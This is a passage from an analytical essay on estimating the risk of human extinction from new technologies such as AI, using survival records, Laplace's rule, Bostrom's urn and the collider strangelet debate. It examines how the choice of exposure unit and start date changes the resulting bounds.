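Setting this equal to 0.05 gives c = 2.996 divided by the sum, or about 3 divided by the sum. For a new technology over its first h years, the 95% upper bound is therefore

1 − exp(−3h^k / sum of age^k).

The table applies the formula to the list of 24 technologies with a 30-year horizon, using 2.996 rather than 3. The last column gives the share of the sum that comes from the seven oldest technologies, from the domestication of plants to iron.

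| k | Hazard rate as a technology ages | 30-year upper bound | Share from the seven oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All at the start | 11.7% | 29% |
| 0.25 | Falls steeply | 5.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | Falls | 2.0% | 71% |
| 0.75 | Falls slowly | 0.62% | 85% |
| 1 | Constant | 0.17% | 92% |
| 1.2 | Rises slowly | 0.06% | 96% |

The first row is the per-technology bound and the row for k = 1 is the technology-year bound. The same formula gives a calendar-year bound of 0.85% if the list has a single entry, human society since the start of farming, with an age of 10,525 years and k = 1.

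The middle row, k = 0.5, is a compromise between counting technologies and counting technology-years. Accumulated hazard grows with the square root of age, so a technology accumulates as much hazard in its first 30 years as in the next 90. The wheel is 68 times as old as the computer but contributes only about eight times as much to the sum. The resulting bound of 2.0% is 12 times the technology-year figure and about a sixth of the per-technology figure.

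The value of k could plausibly be below or above 1. People learn to handle a technology and stop using its dangerous early versions, which would make the hazard fall with age. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as a society grows richer, it gives up more consumption for safety. In their model, this can eventually reduce the total hazard even though each advance in technology raises it. The hazard would instead rise with age if a technology became more powerful or spread until everyone depended on it. The internet, for example, could do much less damage in 1995 than in 2026. Industries with long accident records provide some evidence on which effect is stronger.

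A record with no extinctions is not enough to determine k. For any k, a small enough c makes it almost certain that all 24 technologies would be harmless, so every row of the table is compatible with history. Estimating k requires data that include extinctions. Sandberg cites a study of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with a rich fossil record, which found that k was about 1.2. The chance of extinction rose from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one 40 million years old. There is no comparable data on extinctions caused by technology.

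Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three hazard structures, including one with a temporary "time of perils", fitted to forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk. The median estimate ranged from about 1% to about 49%. Almost all of the difference between the models came from the choice of structure, and it was larger than the uncertainty within any of them.

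### Counting only the early years

The power formula is convenient, but a simpler assumption may be easier to judge. Suppose that a technology has a constant hazard rate for a fixed period after it appears and is safe from then on. If the dangerous period is 30 years, only the first 30 years of each technology count as exposure. Twenty-three of the technologies on the list have been in use for at least that long, and nanotechnology has been in use for 26 years. The total is

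23 × 30 + 26 = 716 technology-years,

compared with 53,036 for the full record. The 30-year bound is 11.8%, almost exactly the per-technology figure. If nanotechnology had already completed its 30 years, the two would be identical.

Technology-years give a low bound only if the later centuries of farming, metals and writing are evidence about the first decades of a new technology. If we leave those centuries out, it makes no difference whether we count technologies or the years they were in use. The longer we assume the dangerous period lasts, the more of those later years we include.

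| Dangerous period after arrival | Technology-years that count | 30-year upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 716 | 11.8% |
| 100 years | 2,162 | 4.1% |
| 300 years | 4,733 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 years | 10,785 | 0.83% |
| No limit | 53,036 | 0.17% |

Someone who quotes 0.17% for AI assumes that a technology is as dangerous after several thousand years as when it is new. A forecaster who thinks a century is long enough to find out whether an invention is deadly should quote about 4%.

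Some forecasters will think that each technology carries both a lump of risk at the start, q, and a constant yearly hazard, r. History then limits a weighted total of the two:

24q + 53,036r ≤ 2.996.

The hazard of a new technology over 30 years is q + 30r. This is greatest when r is zero and q is 2.996/24, which again gives 11.7%. Any mixture of the two gives a lower figure. So someone who cannot tell whether technological risk comes in steps or accumulates with use can rely on the per-technology bound, which holds in every case.

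All these figures are for a technology at the start of its life. For one that is already ten years old, the next 30 years run from age 10 to age 40. With a constant hazard, the bound is still 0.17%. With k = 0.5, it falls from 2.0% to 1.2%. With k = 0, it is zero, because the only dangerous moment has passed. Under the step-risk assumption, the bound for AI therefore depends on whether its step has already happened, is under way or lies ahead.

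### Natural extinction: a good case for calendar years

Calendar years are a sound choice when the danger does not depend on what people have invented. The best example is the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on natural extinction. They assume that early humans faced the same natural hazards as we do, such as asteroids and eruptions, at the same constant rate. To support the constant rate, they cite studies of how long many kinds of species last in the fossil record. If modern medicine or a larger population has made natural extinction less likely, the rate has not been constant, but their upper bound on it still holds.

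Besides the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, they give a much more cautious one of 1 in 14,000. At that rate, humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so they regard any higher rate as almost impossible. The calculation is the same as for the list of 24, but with a stricter cut-off. −ln(0.000001) is 13.8, which divided by 200,000 gives about 1 in 14,000.

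They could also check the result against other evidence, which is rarely possible for technology. The highest estimate they found for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 11.5 per million. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, even counting the smaller ones. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, more often than the 1 in 87,000 bound. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, did not wipe out humans, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

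Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not extend the bounds to human-made dangers, because these did not exist for almost all of the 200,000 years. They give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy thought had at least a one-in-three chance, and perhaps an even chance, of ending in nuclear war. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower figure would give a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound.

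Even so, they think the natural bound is useful when technology makes a natural danger worse. Someone might claim that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The bound cannot refute this claim, but the claim can be true only if modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the risk by at least 14.

### Survivors always count zero extinctions

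A more general objection applies to every calculation from survival. Only survivors can count past extinctions, so the count is always zero, and a result that was certain in advance seems to carry no information.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the number of extinctions was certain but the length of the record was not. They suppose that a species must pass some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own history, and they calculate how likely a 200,000-year record would be for species that reach it. In their first model, this stage has the same chance of occurring each year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, while extinction takes 1,000. Nearly every species then dies out before reaching the stage. The few that reach it do so unusually early, so they typically have a record of about 1,000 years. A species with a 200,000-year record can therefore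 still conclude that its extinction rate was not that high.

In this model, however unlikely the stage is, the correction raises the 1 in 87,000 bound to at most about 1 in 50,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to at most about 1 in 12,000. In the limiting case, the chance of surviving for time t at rate r changes from exp(−rt) to (1 + rt) × exp(−rt). With the 5% cut-off used for the list of 24, the bound there rises by a factor of about 1.6.

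The reply fails if observers cannot appear early. In the fourth model, the ability to study the past takes a fixed time to develop. Any species that can count its past years must therefore have survived at least that long, so only the years after that point are evidence. If the fixed time were 195,000 years, humanity's long record would provide almost no evidence. Models in which the ability develops through many successive stages, or in which the chance of developing it rises sharply over time, give nearly the same result.

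Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt such rigid timing because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process. They also point out that modern human behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in parts of Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups developed this behaviour more than 100,000 years before others, the timing was probably not fixed.

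The defence is weaker for technology, because the same development produces both the observers and the dangers. Rigid timing is also easier to believe, because anyone who dates the first farms and calculates an upper bound must live after the invention of writing, and probably after printing and much of modern science.

In a rough worst case, nobody could have made the calculation before 1900, so only exposure since then counts. This leaves eight new technologies, 126 calendar years and 2,633 technology-years, which include the years since 1900 for the older technologies.

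| Counting unit | 30-year bound, full record | 30-year bound, exposure since 1900 only |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11.7% | 31% |
| Calendar year | 0.85% | 51% |
| Technology-year | 0.17% | 3.4% |

All three bounds rise, by a factor of 60 for calendar years, 20 for technology-years and less than three for technologies. The increase is largest for the units that depend most on ancient exposure. The true correction is probably smaller, because people could have made a version of the calculation before 1900.

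For natural hazards, other species offer a check that does not depend on our own survival; for technology, the nearest equivalent would be other civilisations. *Superintelligence 27* includes an argument of this kind from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect around 10^22 stars and see no sign that anyone has spread among them, so at least one stage between a lifeless star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage lies ahead of us, most civilisations at our level fail. Amodei adds that a hostile AI spreading through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it, so seeing neither is evidence for dangers other than that kind of AI. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay at home. The hard stage may also lie far in the past, for example at the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is not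 evidence about the risk from technology.

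## Does the size of the unit matter, or the kind?

A forecaster can change the unit of exposure in two ways. The first is to divide the same exposure into smaller pieces, for example by counting days instead of years. This multiplies the past record and the future horizon by the same number, so each year keeps the same weight relative to the others. The second is to measure a different quantity, such as people or economic output. A year in the 2020s then counts many times more than a year in the 1750s, because far more people are alive and they produce far more.

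People confuse the two because both look like a decision about what to call a trial. The size of the pieces has no effect at all on the upper bounds calculated so far. After n trials without an event, the bound on the risk over the next m trials is

1 − 0.05^(m/n).

The upper bound depends only on the ratio of m to n, and smaller units multiply both by the same number, so the bound stays the same. The 70-fold gap on the list of 24 technologies therefore comes entirely from the kind of unit. But the best-known formula for an estimate does depend on the size of the unit.

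### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance p of the event and that, before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

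∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance of n + m trials without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more uneventful trials after n uneventful ones, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is what remains:

m/(n + m + 1).

After n trials without the event, the estimated chance that it occurs on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding two trials to the record, one with the event and one without. After 24 technologies and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next technology causes one is 1/26, or 3.8%, about a third of the 11.7% upper bound.

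### Coarse trials and fine ones

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that when trials are few and long, the rule's estimate depends heavily on how the period is divided into trials. In their example, seismologists have watched a region for ten years without recording an earthquake and are asked for the chance of one in the next ten. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gets 1 in 3. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. With N trials in each decade, the answer is N/(2N + 1).

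| Ten years counted as | Chance of an earthquake in ten years, before any data | Chance in the next ten years, after ten without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 50% | 33.3% |
| 10 years | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| 120 months | 99.2% | 49.8% |
| 3,652 days | 99.97% | 49.99% |

The seismologists disagree because they began with different beliefs. Treating every chance per decade as equally likely differs from treating every chance per year as equally likely, as the middle column shows. The forecasts in the last column settle at 50% as the trials get finer, but the starting beliefs become unreasonable. Under the daily version, an earthquake within ten years is almost certain before any data are considered.

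### A rule that ignores the size of the pieces

To remove the dependence on size, Sevilla and Erdil take the fine-grained limit. Suppose a record of length T has no events, and we want the chance of an event within a further time t. Cut the record into N equal pieces, so that the horizon contains N × t/T of them. Putting these numbers into Laplace's formula and simplifying gives

t/(T + t + T/N).

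The last term in the denominator, T/N, is the length of one piece. As the pieces shrink it vanishes, which leaves

t/(T + t).

The chance of no event is then 1/(1 + t/T), the form in which Sevilla and Erdil state the rule. The size of a piece matters only when one piece is a noticeable fraction of the record and horizon together. For the 10,525 calendar years of the list of 24, Laplace's rule gives a 30-year risk of 0.284% whether we count in years or in days.

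Sevilla and Erdil also work with the yearly rate of events. They look for a starting belief about the rate that stays the same under any change of time unit, which requires a weight on each rate proportional to 1/rate. If S events have occurred in time T, the chance of none in a further time t is then (1 + t/T)^(−S). If no events have occurred, this chance is always 1, which would mean that the event can never happen. They therefore add one imaginary event to the count, which again gives 1/(1 + t/T).

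The imaginary event makes very low rates unlikely by assumption. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, or when the record is much shorter than the horizon. For earthquakes, real events gradually correct the starting assumption. Based on the last three magnitude 8 earthquakes in Chile, their formula gave a 62% chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's rule gave 76%. Based on fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, the formula gave 56% and Laplace's rule gave 60%. A record of human extinctions can never include a real event, so the imaginary one keeps its full influence.

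The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993, but derived it without using trials or rates. He assumed that we observe a process at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of the lifetime already past is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the process has lasted a time T, it will last at least another t only if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t). The chance of this is T/(T + t), or 1/(1 + t/T). Sevilla and Erdil point out that their imaginary event has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to look at any moment.

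None of this narrows the gap between units of different kinds. Over 30 years, the time-invariant rule gives 0.28% if we count the list's calendar years, and 0.057% for one technology if we count technology-years. Half a technology is not a meaningful trial, so we keep Laplace's original rule when counting technologies, which gives 3.8%. The highest figure is 68 times the lowest, almost the same ratio as between the upper bounds.

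### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Many discussions of technological risk compare inventing to drawing balls from an urn. In Bostrom's version, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

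Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the method secret or removed the materials from circulation, and many cities would have burned. Nobody could have known whether the bomb would be that easy to make until physicists had done the work.

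In the urn model, the natural unit of exposure is the invention, and the danger comes when a ball is drawn. Bostrom doesn't count the balls drawn, and any count would be hard to defend because the paper's definition of technology includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies. The hypothesis in the title is only that the urn contains at least one black ball, which is compatible with any fraction of black balls above zero. It also concerns a less severe event than extinction. For most of the paper, devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

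*Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) starts from the urn to quantify the risk of global catastrophe from human ingenuity. Engler and Fischer reason that if the urn does contain a black ball, someone needs to assess that risk.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats technological development as essentially random, which suits a thought experiment but is a very crude model of the real world. Inventions build on earlier ones, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and locate the dangerous ones before anyone reaches them. For a base rate, this means that inventions are not independent draws. One invention can make later ones more dangerous or protect against them, and Laplace's rule accounts for neither effect.

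### Four stand-ins for a draw

Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020) combines this urn with Laplace's rule and narrows the definition of a black ball to one that causes human extinction. Nobody knows how many balls people have drawn, so Harling tried four quantities that might track that number, counting both people and output from 1750. The table's first four columns of numbers follow from Harling's inputs and Laplace's rule, and the last applies the 95% upper bound to the same inputs.

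| One draw | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Future divided by past | Chance of extinction | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28.5% | 70% |
| A year of one person's life | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 1.6 | 62% | 99% |
| $1 billion of output | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 9.5 | 90.5% | Over 99.99% |

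The post contains two slips, neither of which changes its argument. It gives the second result as 28.4%, but 100/351 is 28.5%. It also gives the expected number of person-years as 10 × 10^12, but the calculation correctly uses 10^12 (ten billion people living for a century). The larger number would have raised the result from 62% to 94%.

Harling tried several sizes of draw, suspected that the choice of unit made little difference to the answer, and asked readers whether this was true in general. The size of the unit does make little difference. Draws of a trillion dollars give the same 90.5% as draws of a billion, and draws of $100 trillion still give 90.3%, because the extra term in the denominator is only one draw, which is negligible beside the rest. Changing the kind of unit matters much more, since going from years to output since 1750 raises the result from 28.5% to 90.5%.

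### Why growing quantities give high figures

When the draws are small, the estimated chance of an event depends only on the ratio of future to past exposure. If that ratio is R, the chance is R/(1 + R).

The rule gives the event a one-half chance of occurring each time the accumulated exposure doubles. If exposure is measured in calendar time, a record of 10,000 years takes another 10,000 years to double. On Harling's figures, accumulated output would double more than three times in a century, and the chance of escaping the event would halve with each doubling.

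Future growth explains only part of this. Harling assumed that output would grow by 2% a year, and the century's total implies current output of about $120 trillion a year. If growth stopped today, output over the next century would still total about $12 quadrillion, three times the total since 1750, because current output is so far above the historical average. The estimate would then be 75%.

With steady growth the length of the record drops out altogether. If exposure has always grown at a yearly rate g, the accumulated total grows at the same rate and is (1 + g)^h times as large after h years. The chance of at least one event in those years is therefore

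1 − 1/(1 + g)^h.

With 2% growth, the estimated chance of extinction is 45% over 30 years and 86% over a century. A society that had grown safely at that rate for 5,000 years would get the same estimates as one that had done so for 500, so they are little evidence of how dangerous inventions are. Most of the 90% comes from assuming that every billion dollars of output carries the same chance of extinction, whether in 1750 or 2100, and that before considering any evidence, this chance could have been anything.

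A weaker conclusion still holds: if danger scales with output or population, past exposure is small compared with the exposure to come, so an uneventful past is weak reassurance. Harling drew this conclusion and advised against taking the model too literally. Harling also suggested that black balls may lie deeper in the urn, so that drawing one becomes more likely as technology grows more powerful. The early draws would then be even weaker evidence.

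### An urn that might hold no black balls

In a comment on Harling's post, Nuño Sempere wrote that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high. Under the rule, every event is certain given enough time, even one that has never happened. Sempere would assign some probability to the urn having no black balls, which would eventually bring the estimated risk close to zero.

Suppose we begin with a 10% chance that the urn is harmless and otherwise follow Laplace's rule. After 250 yearly draws without a black ball, the chance that it is harmless has risen to 97%, and the risk for the next century is 1%, compared with 28.5% under Laplace's rule alone. If we make the draws daily, the risk is 0.003%, so the size of the unit matters again, by a factor of about 350.

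The reason is the starting probabilities shown in the earthquake table. With daily trials, Laplace's rule initially gives an early event a probability close to 1. When no early event occurs, the probability of the harmless urn rises far more than it would with yearly trials. The time-invariant rule avoids this problem only by assuming that the event will happen eventually.

The record cannot show whether that assumption is right. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a LessWrong essay, observes that statistics cannot show whether the urn holds a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. Anyone who allows that the urn may hold no black ball therefore has to state how large they thought the risk was before looking at the record, and for what amount of exposure.

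### Years, researchers and computing power as trials

There is a worked example of this in forecasting, though for an event that people were trying to bring about. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It treats each unit of research effort since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that failed to produce AGI.

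Laplace's rule gives absurd results at the start of such a record. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, researchers who used it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced the built-in 50% with a chosen chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/a, the formula becomes

m/(n + m + a − 1).

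Laplace's rule is the case a = 2. After 64 years of failure, it gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, for success in the next 16 years. Davidson's central choice, a = 300, was based on the histories of other ambitious technologies and gives 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson then changed the kind of trial. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent working on AI. In another, it was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. The central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Davidson expected both inputs to keep growing at their recent rates, so a disproportionate number of trials fell in the years up to 2036.

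Results differ by a factor of four between kinds of unit here, compared with about 90 across Harling's results. One reason is the low starting chance. When a is 300, it makes up most of the denominator, so the counts of past and future trials matter less. The starting chance also has a large effect of its own. With calendar years alone, the values Davidson found plausible gave results from 1% to 9%.

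Davidson also counted percentage increases rather than amounts. Doubling a total takes about 70 increases of 1%, whether the total is a thousand researcher-years or a million. If Harling had counted output this way, and accumulated output had grown at a steady rate since 1750, every year would have contained the same number of draws, and the result would have been about 28%, the same as for calendar years. Two people who both measure exposure by output can therefore get 28% or 90%, depending on whether they think the danger comes with each extra dollar or each extra percent.

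Davidson averaged the kinds of trial instead of choosing one. The central case started with intuitive weights of 30% on each kind and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built, then adjusted them for the failure to build it so far. For versions that start the count in ancient times, Epoch AI describes also weighting each year by the world's population or economic growth at the time. This keeps thousands of years in which few people were inventing anything from outweighing the modern record. The same weighting would remove most of the ancient exposure that lowers the calendar-year bound for the list of 24.

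### Counting collisions instead of years

More uneventful years will not settle which kind of unit is right. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post about AI, argues that such years fit rival models about equally well, so a person's estimate still depends on the model they started with. This holds for models that agree about the past and differ about which future exposure matters, but long survival does count against models with a high yearly risk. The post contrasts this with asteroids, where estimates converge because the mechanism is understood and observations are regular. One reader replied that there is plenty of evidence about mechanisms for AI too.

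In one case from particle physics, a mechanism did determine the unit. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. The new machine had no safety record when measured in years of operation. But cosmic rays have always caused high-energy collisions between heavy nuclei, and if strangelets were dangerous, those collisions should have produced them too.

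Physicists could therefore count natural collisions as past exposure. If n comparable collisions have happened without a disaster, the rule of three limits the risk from a machine that makes m collisions to about 3m/n. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had earlier applied similar reasoning to a different fear, that a collider might trigger a change in the vacuum that would destroy all stable matter. They found that a collider was far less likely to trigger this change than natural collisions were to have already triggered it somewhere in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now.

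To assess the strangelet risk, Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. Dar and colleagues relied on how rarely stars explode, since strangelets should destroy stars too. Counting collisions has a justification that counting person-years or dollars lacks. According to physical theory, the danger would come from individual collisions, so a natural collision counts as a trial of the same kind if it is comparable.

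Adrian Kent questioned that condition in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Converting natural collisions into an equivalent number of collider collisions requires assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move, how stable they are and how they interact with nuclei. Busza and colleagues calculated bounds under three sets of assumptions. Their revised figures for a ten-year run ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 500,000. Neither group said how confident anyone should be in the assumptions, and Kent argued that the bounds meant little without this. There may also have been too few natural collisions to give a strong enough bound.

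Kent found further mistakes in how the physicists projected their bounds into the future. Dar and colleagues had a bound of 1 in 50 million for ten years and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. If the true risk equalled the bound, the collider would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The bound showed only that the collider was unlikely to destroy the Earth very early in such a period.

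Busza and colleagues first described bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the description after Kent's criticism. In *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, Kent (2025) recalls that colleagues resisted even the argument from expected deaths. Kent thinks the physicists' argument would meet much stronger opposition today.

Kent also calculated how low a bound would have to be to match existing safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of an event that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. Scaling that limit to the whole population of the Earth gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 10^15. Showing from collision counts alone that the machine meets this limit would require a natural record with about 3 × 10^15 times as many comparable collisions as the machine makes in a year.

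## What counts as one technology, and when does its exposure begin?

No theory defines a technology the way physical theory defined a trial for the collider, as a collision of a particular kind. After choosing a unit, a forecaster still has to decide whether farming is one technology or hundreds, whether the internet began in 1969 or 1995, and how long people must use an invention before it counts as survived. Each decision changes some of the bounds but not others.

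### Splitting and merging

The list of 24 has a single entry for the domestication of plants, but it could have had a separate entry for each crop. People began to domesticate wheat in the Fertile Crescent nearly 11,000 years ago, according to *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication*. *Altered regulation of flowering expands growth ranges and maximizes yields* dates the first domestic rice, in southern China, to as early as 9,000 years ago. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* gives about the same age for maize in Mexico.

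Replacing the one entry with separate entries for wheat, rice and maize triples the number of technologies counted for it. It would also triple the technology-years, from 10,525 to 31,575, if farmers had started growing all three crops at the same time. With 9,000 years each for rice and maize, the total is 28,525, or 2.7 times the original. The number of calendar years stays at 10,525 because farmers were already growing wheat in every year that rice and maize would add.

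| Version of the list | Technologies | Technology-years | 30-year bound, by technology | 30-year bound, by calendar year | 30-year bound, by technology-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 53,036 | 11.7% | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| Plants and animals merged into "farming" | 23 | 43,011 | 12.2% | 0.85% | 0.21% |
| Plants split into wheat, rice and maize | 26 | 71,036 | 10.9% | 0.85% | 0.13% |
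| Electricity split into five parts | 28 | 53,600 | 10.1% | 0.85% | 0.17% |

The crop dates are disputed. *Unravelling domestication* dates the start of rice's evolution under cultivation to only around 6,000 years ago, but starting rice's exposure 3,000 years later leaves the technology-year bound at 0.13%. The five parts of electricity in the last row are the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and the transmission line. Like the laser, they are too recent to change the technology-year bound much.

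Splitting can go much further. *Advances in Genomics Approaches* counts 2,500 domesticated plant species, of which 250 are fully domesticated. Counting each of the 250 as a technology brings the list to 273 entries and lowers the per-technology bound to 1.1%. Counting all 2,500 lowers it to 0.12%, which is below the technology-year bound on the original list, even though there is no new evidence about how dangerous inventions are.

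Merging has the opposite effect. Bekar and colleagues report that some economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while others accept many more. The short list is steam, electricity and, with some doubt, information technology. The list of 24 has fourteen entries for the same period. Cutting those fourteen to three, with the computer standing for information technology, raises the per-technology bound from 19% to 63% and the technology-year bound over 30 years from 5% to 18%. The calendar-year bound stays at 31% because steam is on both lists and its 241 years cover the whole period.

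These changes are harmless if the forecaster treats AI in the same way as the past. Suppose we split each of n past technologies into s parts and split AI into s parts as well. The record now contains n × s trials, and AI will add s more, so the bound on the risk from AI as a whole is

1 − 0.05^(s/(n × s)) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The s cancels, as it does with crops. If wheat, rice and maize had started together, the record of agriculture alone would limit the risk from each one to 0.28% over 30 years. Agriculture consists of all three, so its limit would still be 0.85%. The bound changes only when someone splits past technologies but not AI, or splits AI but not past technologies. Someone who counts the three crops separately but counts AI once is comparing a single crop with something closer to agriculture as a whole.

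Bekar and colleagues suggest treating a technology as the whole body of knowledge needed to do a job, such as generating and distributing electricity. They think arguments over which component is the real technology are unproductive. For example, they count biotechnology as a whole as the general-purpose technology, while some researchers count recombinant DNA. Under this rule, wheat, rice and maize are one technology, and AI is probably one too. However, the rule comes from the study of economic growth, so the technologies it identifies may not each be a separate chance of disaster.

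Splitting a technology also assumes that its parts are independent trials. Wheat and maize were developed separately on different continents, but any danger from depending on stored grain would apply to both. If two crops would always have succeeded or failed together, they count as one trial. Other dangers arise only when technologies combine. Bekar and colleagues give biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as examples of technologies that already interact, and all three depend on computers and electricity. A count of separate technologies leaves out a disaster that needs two of them together, but a count of calendar years includes it.

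### Invention or wide use?

A technology rarely has a clear first year. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that the date of the change is debatable. A forecaster who counts exposure from invention includes decades when few people had the technology. Counting from wide use leaves out those decades but requires a definition of wide use.

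Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, offer a definition that others can check. They date a technology's start to the year when the median American industry reaches 1% adoption. Electricity then begins in 1894, when it supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing sector, although Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and New York's first large power station from 1882. Information technology begins in 1971, nearly two decades after mainframe computers predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Jovanovic and Rousseau do not insist that 1% is the right threshold, but it is useful because they apply it to both technologies.

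They also treat an era as over once adoption levels off. Using that rule to count exposure to disaster would cut electricity's record from 132 years to 35 and leave out the whole period in which nearly everyone in rich countries has depended on it.

The internet has at least three plausible start dates. One is September 1969, when ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, got its first node at a university in Los Angeles, according to the Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997). Another is 1 January 1983, when ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the shared rules that let separate networks connect. Info Nexus' *History of the Internet* treats this as the technical birth of the modern internet. A third is 1995, when the last restrictions on commercial traffic ended with the closure of NSFNET, a publicly funded network, according to Wikipedia's *History of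 the Internet*. The next table gives the bounds for the internet and the computer, each taken alone.

| Technology and starting point | Start | Years to 2026 | Upper bound per year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet: first ARPANET node | 1969 | 57 | 5.3% | 79% |
| Internet: switch to TCP/IP | 1983 | 43 | 7.0% | 88% |
| Internet: open to all commercial traffic | 1995 | 31 | 9.7% | 94% |
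| Computer: start date in the list of 24 | 1945 | 81 | 3.7% | 67% |
| Computer: 1% adoption in the median sector | 1971 | 55 | 5.4% | 80% |
| Computer: clearly general-purpose | 1990 | 36 | 8.3% | 92% |

Start dates matter much more for a single young technology than for a long list dominated by old ones. Moving the internet's start from 1995 back to 1969 cuts its yearly bound by almost half, but the added years deserve little weight because a network with a single node could not have harmed anyone outside one laboratory. On the full list, the same move adds 26 technology-years to 53,036, and the bound does not visibly change.

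The choice of start date matters less for an old technology such as agriculture. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies obtain food, dates the earliest cereals with clearly domestic features to 12,000 to 11,000 years ago and mentions evidence that people cultivated wild cereals before that. *Between domestication and civilization* describes domestication as a process that took 2,000 to 3,000 years and ended in western Asia around 7500 to 7000 BC. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars disagree about what the first steps looked like and how long they took. For agriculture alone, starting 12,000 years ago gives a 30-year bound of 0.75%, and starting in 7000 BC gives 0.99%. This 3,000-year difference changes the bound by less than a third, whereas a 26-year difference in the internet's start date nearly doubles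 its yearly figure.

### Starting when global harm was possible

A third starting point is when the technology could first have caused the event. This is a demanding test for human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive, and that the collapse of civilisation does not necessarily mean extinction either. A process that destroys the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone who is left.

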